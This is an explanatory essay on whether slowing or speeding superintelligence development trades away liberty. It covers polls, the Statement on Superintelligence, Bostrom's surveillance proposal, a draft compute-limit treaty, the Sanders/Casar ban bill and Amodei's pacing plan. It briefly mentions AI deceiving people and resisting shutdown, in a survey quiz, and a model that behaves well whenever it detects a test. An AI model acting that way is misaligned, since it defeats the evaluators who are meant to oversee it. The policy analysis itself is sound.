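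### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction lists losses of freedom and civil liberties among the dangers, alongside extinction.

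Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. By early 2026 more than 133,000 people had signed, according to Rost. The range of signatories shows that opposition crosses political lines, but they are self-selected and make up fewer than one in 60,000 people worldwide.

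The two conditions divide the decision sensibly. Scientists judge whether superintelligence would be safe, the public judges whether it wants it built, and neither can lift the ban alone. But the statement doesn't define "broad" or "strong", or name anyone to decide when the conditions have been met. A government could therefore declare them met whenever it wanted to go ahead, or delay indefinitely if it didn't.

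In the weeks before publication, the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults, after first describing superhuman AI to them as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the institute published, counts 64% as "not bought in", made up of 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only 16% wanted development to continue as normal or as fast as possible.

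Bostrom's model implies that old people have the most to gain from hurrying. In this survey, however, the unconvinced tended to be older and the enthusiasts tended to be young men. Older people may doubt that the cures will come, or they may care more about their grandchildren's future. About 58% of all respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so many people see the appeal and still want to wait.

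Among people who scored high on a quiz about AI, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. This is weak evidence that informed people favour caution, because the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive humans and resist being shut down. People who knew about these problems got higher scores, which made some link between scores and worry almost certain. People who called themselves experts, by contrast, were more open to unrestricted development.

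### What the latest polls found

Three polls from late September 2026 asked Americans about the speed of AI or superintelligence. Labow reports one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute. The others appear in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

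| Source | Sample and date | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |
| Quinnipiac University | Adults, published 30 September | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% slow down |
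| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, end of September | Whether they support companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

Poll answers depend heavily on the choices offered. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But when Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, fewer than a third of respondents chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports on another September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

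The word "companies" may also have affected the answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some people who oppose companies building superintelligence might accept a public project. In late spring, only 22% of respondents to a YouGov (2026) poll agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence.

Some poll questions produce answers more favorable to AI. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. People can hold that view and still think AI is developing too fast. Rivalry with China doesn't seem to change many minds. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries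 like China.

Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans don't want AI development to speed up. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular policy, and they cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

### Why a poll is not consent

Approval in a poll isn't consent. A patient who tells a pollster that she approves of heart surgery hasn't agreed to an operation. Consent is permission for a particular person to do a particular thing, given by someone who knows that her answer will have consequences. People who answer a poll know that little will follow from it, may have thought about the subject for only ten seconds, and can't give permission for the millions of people who weren't polled. For the same reasons, opposition in a poll doesn't amount to a prohibition.

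Polls can still show that a claim of consent is false, for example if an AI company said that the public had accepted AI by using it. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, but only 16% were bought in on superhuman AI, so most regular users can't have been. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who stopped using chatbots would likewise still have to live in a world with a superintelligence if one were built.

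### If a majority chose AI first

Suppose that, after a fair campaign with a free press, 60% of Americans voted to make AGI the country's main goal. They would be exercising collective self-determination, so people who put that freedom first would have to accept the result, even if they had voted against it. The government could then raise taxes to pay for research, build power stations and change copyright law. Opponents such as Yunits could still say "Live Free or Die. Maybe AGI".

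The majority's authority would still have limits. If Rawls is right that a society may not trade basic liberties for economic gain, the majority could not take them away from the other 40%. The majority also could not agree to a risk of extinction on behalf of people in other countries. Someone who ranks welfare above liberty may reject the first limit, but should find the second harder to dismiss, because foreigners' lives count in any calculation of welfare.

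A patient can also withdraw her consent until the anaesthetic takes effect. Voters should have the same chance, with another vote before each major step and honest reports on what the previous step revealed. If they instead voted to suspend elections and silence critics until AGI arrived, they could not withdraw their consent when the forecasts proved wrong or the risk proved higher than expected, and people who came of age in the meantime would never have consented.

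## Restricting freedom in order to slow or stop AI

People who want to slow AI down also ask for limits on freedom now in return for a better future. Representative Greg Casar of Texas says superintelligence could endanger Americans' "security, freedom, and lives" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). His bill would ban it and let courts jail people for up to 20 years for trying to build it. Proposals for slowing AI range from a wait of two or three months between models to constant surveillance of everyone on Earth.

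### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom set out the case for that surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn a black ball yet, but there is no known way to uninvent a technology.

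His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today's world is vulnerable because governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make governments cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would welcome mass destruction.

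In one of Bostrom's examples, anybody can make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it, that is 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. The threat of prison wouldn't deter someone who didn't care about being caught. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers by changing people's motives might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. Giving up dangerous lines of research can help, but he thinks stopping invention everywhere would itself be a catastrophe.

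Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing and global government. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. He argues that a country that refused to take part because it valued privacy would endanger all the others, as a failed state does by sheltering terrorists.

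Bostrom gives no overall verdict on building this, but he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and push people into bland conformity. Brewer (2022) argues in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea. It would also be hard to tell whether the system was still needed, because if no catastrophe happened, its operators could say it was working.

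AI makes mass surveillance cheaper, and superintelligence might itself be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If people could one day train a dangerous AI on a home computer, governments would have to accept the danger or watch every home. Some opponents of superintelligence want to act now, while training still takes thousands of expensive chips, partly so that governments never have to make that choice.

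### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The treaty's main limits would depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

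| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training and can monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years if run at full speed. The upper limit is so strict that developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but couldn't train them much further.

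Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have 120 days to move the chips to a declared site. Inspectors could install cameras there, measure the electricity use and rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They might also fit the chips with a remote off switch.

These limits would soon fail if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, to keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip after three years. After five years, the limit would apply even to a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

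They would therefore ban research into better AI chips and better ways of training general-purpose AI. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum.

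The number of people under watch depends on which groups the officials include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that the main chip companies employ about a million people.

### How long the treaty would last

The draft treaty sets no end date for the halt. Scher and colleagues say that a halt might need to last decades, until researchers have a record of solving problems of AI control and agree that their methods work. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that allows for a longer one.

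A halt that long is hard to justify on the person-affecting view. Suppose that superintelligence would save everyone it didn't kill, and that a halt would remove a 10% risk of extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use. Launching immediately would kill 800 million people on average. At 62 million deaths a year, more people than that would die during a halt of over about 13 years. For a 30-year halt to save as many people as died during it, it would have to remove a risk of about 23%. Someone who also counts future generations could accept a far longer wait, and so could someone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that the risk may be much higher than 10%.

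Ending the treaty would be difficult. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its executive council, and the council could amend the treaty only if both agreed, so either could block a proposal to lift the ban. Other countries could suggest changes, but the council could ignore them. Billions of people would therefore live under rules made by two governments they can't vote out. The Chinese Communist Party would also have a say in what American scientists may teach.

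A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, members could still enforce the ban by sabotaging its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. As safeguards against government abuse, they propose narrow powers, transparency and shared international control.

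Their comparison is convincing if the alternative is an unregulated race, but a country could also regulate AI companies without tracking individual scientists. The safeguards would also protect some people better than others. An American researcher could challenge an abusive official in court, but a Chinese researcher would have much less protection if her government used the treaty as an excuse to watch her. Shared control wouldn't help her if the other members cared only about stopping AI.

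### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Two concern freedom most directly. A government might build "a strong control apparatus" to enforce the pause, which might make the future more totalitarian. Or a short pause might become "a de facto permaban" because officials kept extending it without ever calling it permanent.

A pause could also fail to make anyone safer. If governments exempted national security, AI work would move into the armed forces, where the public could see less of it and it could help someone plan a coup. If developers stopped training while chips and methods kept improving, they might make a sudden and dangerous leap in AI capabilities once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Campaigners could also become violent, or provoke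 AI companies into uniting against them and playing down the risks.

The likely harms of a pause depend on who carries it out. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company pausing to use its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new police powers, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but would bring more bureaucracy and a greater risk of abuse. An international ban might prevent a secret military race if inspectors could enter military sites, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent because nobody anywhere could continue the work. He sees some promise in a smaller deal in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

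Scher and colleagues address several of these worries. They would restrict research so that methods didn't keep improving during the halt, and they would cover military projects as well as companies. They also point out that treaties with no end date can end. The United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of nuclear missiles indefinitely in 1987, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

But most of these answers require more control. Preventing a leap after the pause means restricting what scientists may study, closing the military exemption means inspecting secret sites, and stopping developers from moving abroad means enforcing the ban everywhere. Without much of the apparatus that Bostrom fears, some AI development would probably continue during the pause.

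### Research and computing as liberties

Some opponents of restrictions regard computing as a right. In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a "right to compute" law. It connects owning and using computers with the rights to property and free expression, and requires any government restriction on lawful computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has promoted a model version.

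A law like Montana's would still allow some limits on AI. Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, so judges would mostly have to decide whether the danger was real and whether a milder rule would be enough. Congress could also override the law, since it is a state law. But it does put the burden of proof on the government. The draft treaty does the reverse by treating any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

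Banning research raises a more serious problem, since researchers communicate their findings by speaking and writing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the constitution protects source code as speech. Scher and colleagues respond that the government has restricted technical information before. A 1946 law made information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996.

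These precedents are mixed. The courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The encryption rules are arguably a warning, because the technology that officials considered too dangerous to spread now protects online banking and private messages all over the world.

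Rawls would treat limits on chips and limits on research differently, because owning a large cluster of chips is not one of his basic liberties, but teaching and publishing are part of free speech. He allows basic liberties to be restricted only for the sake of liberty. Opponents of superintelligence can reasonably say that their restrictions would meet this rule, because an AI that nobody could control might end every liberty. Their argument fits the rule better than a promise of wealth does. But when Rawls discusses religious freedom, he also says that a government may restrict it only on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. Researchers disagree enormously about the risk of extinction from AI, so a research ban would be difficult to defend on those terms today.

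### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026, and it has not become law. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval to release such systems. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

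The bill covers much more than its title suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that only matched humans would usually count as AGI. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, goes further and argues that, based on the sponsors' description of the bill, AI already in use has the traits it would ban.

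This criticism has some force. Models already outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, and "broad range" has no obvious boundary, so an engineer may not know whether her next model will match humans across enough tasks to make her a criminal. Vague wording matters more when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or the "corporate death penalty" for a company. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but an engineer building a bomb knows that she is doing so.

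Sanders and Casar have a good reply to anyone who sees the bill as an attack on freedom. On their view, the ban limits the freedom of a few companies to protect everyone else's. Sanders's office quotes him as saying that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not control humanity's future, and that the public must decide it. The office also points out that AI companies promised to stop if their models became too dangerous, and accuses them of racing ahead anyway.

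However, a permanent ban goes further than this argument requires. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied, but Sanders and Casar propose no condition for lifting theirs. A future Congress could repeal their law, so it would at least be easier to undo than the draft treaty.

The Act would also restrict Americans before anyone knew whether other countries would follow. It directs the government to seek international agreements, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If no agreement followed, Americans would have given up a freedom for very little extra safety.

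In March, Sanders had introduced another open-ended restriction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Congress has struggled to pass any major AI law, so the moratorium could last for years simply because legislators couldn't agree.

### Slowing down without stopping

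On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Building these tools would restrict almost nobody, and a later slowdown would depend less on guesswork and trust. Governments would still have to decide when to use them.

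In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside AI companies. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The 90-day wait is meant to keep companies from going through several generations of models before anyone understands the first, which could happen if each model helps to build its successor. The measure is fairly mild. By METR's estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so one wait would delay progress by less than one doubling. If the wait applied to five successive models, AGI might come up to 15 months later. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because engineers could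 do other useful work in the meantime.

Unlike the draft treaty, this plan wouldn't require officials to monitor scientists across the country. Its main weakness is that 90 days may not be long enough to find a hidden fault, particularly in a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. A company in another country could also ignore the wait. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that established companies would gain from rules that hurt their competitors. Amodei runs one of those companies, so the suspicion is reasonable, but his interest in the rules doesn't show that the rules are bad. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the wait only to the most capable models and letting independent evaluators decide which models qualify.

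### The long reflection

Some philosophers want to slow AI down for a different reason. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a *long reflection*, in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill discusses the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If people had locked in the values of 1700, slavery might have lasted forever, and today's values probably contain serious mistakes too. Superintelligence could make such mistakes permanent, so both philosophers would rather keep options open. Spending a few centuries on reflection would take up a small part of a future that could last millions of years.

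Goldstein and Salib object in *Liberalism Forever* that a long reflection would have to block ordinary economic growth. An economy that grew by 3% a year would be about 370 times as large after 200 years (1.03²⁰⁰). Growth on that scale would transform how people live, what they value and who holds power, even if the reflection was unfinished. To prevent this, a government would have to stop people all over the world from inventing, investing and trading as they chose, which would restrict far more freedom than a ban on training large AI models.

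Ord expects most people to go on with their lives during the long reflection, and would avoid only steps that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. This answers part of the objection, but somebody would have to decide which steps those were. If one country wanted to settle another planet or let parents redesign their children's genes, the rest of the world would need the power to stop it. MacAskill admits that the idea is paradoxical, since people might have to lock in some institutions to keep everything else from being locked in. He doubts that a full long reflection will happen.

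The objection is much weaker against a shorter delay. At 3% a year, output grows about 2.4-fold in 30 years, and societies have adapted to changes of that size before. So people can favour a pause to make AI safer without supporting two centuries of reflection. They should say which they mean, because the two require very different amounts of control.

### One test for both sides

Restrictions that speed up AI and restrictions that slow it down should be judged by the same five questions: how many people they restrict, how severely, for how long, who can end them, and what can't be undone if they fail. The table applies these questions to two restrictions of each kind and to Bostrom's surveillance system.

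| Restriction | People restricted | Severity | Duration | Who can end it | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a town's vote on a data centre | Usually thousands | Loss of one local decision | Permanent for that site | State legislators, for future sites only | The loss of the farmland |
| Suspending elections until AGI | A whole country | Loss of the vote | Until the rulers say AGI has arrived | The rulers | Possibly their hold on power |
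| Waiting 60–90 days between models | Staff of a few companies | Delay | Months per model | Legislators | Deaths during the delay |
| The draft treaty | Thousands of researchers, perhaps many more | Loss of some research, teaching and publishing | No end date | The United States and China together | Deaths during the delay, and possibly the system of control |
| The High-tech Panopticon | Everyone | Constant surveillance | While the danger lasts | Whoever runs it | Possibly their hold on power |

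The table counts only the people whom a government directly prevents from doing something. A halt would also affect patients who might have lived longer with better AI, and a race would expose everyone to whatever the companies built. These effects also matter, but counting them as lost liberties would hide the difference between restricting someone and failing to help her.

The last question is often the hardest, because each side fears something irreversible. A delay is usually easier to reverse than the loss of control over a superintelligence, although ending the delay can't bring back the people who died in the meantime. But a pause could also become permanent, so the usual claim that caution keeps options open depends on who can end the pause.

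If a tiny chance of a vast reward justifies jailing critics, then by the same arithmetic a tiny chance of extinction justifies making everyone wear a camera around their neck. Anyone who supports one of these restrictions but rejects the calculation behind the other should explain why the same doubts don't apply to their own calculation.

A restriction that lasts "until AI is safe" is as open to dispute as one that lasts "until AGI arrives", so either one should have a fixed end date or an independent judge to decide when it ends. Governments might also break a promise to end a pause, since they can always find another danger. In past emergencies, they held on longest to powers that cost them little. A halt to AI would reduce a government's tax revenue and economic growth every year, which would put pressure on it to lift the halt. Monitoring a few thousand scientists is cheap, so it could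 easily continue after the halt ended.

A treaty could reduce this danger by expiring after five years unless both leading countries renewed it, and by requiring governments to delete their files on researchers when it ended. It could also limit chips but leave teaching and publishing alone. That would protect free speech, but training methods would keep improving and need fewer chips, and within a few years inspectors might need to search people's homes.
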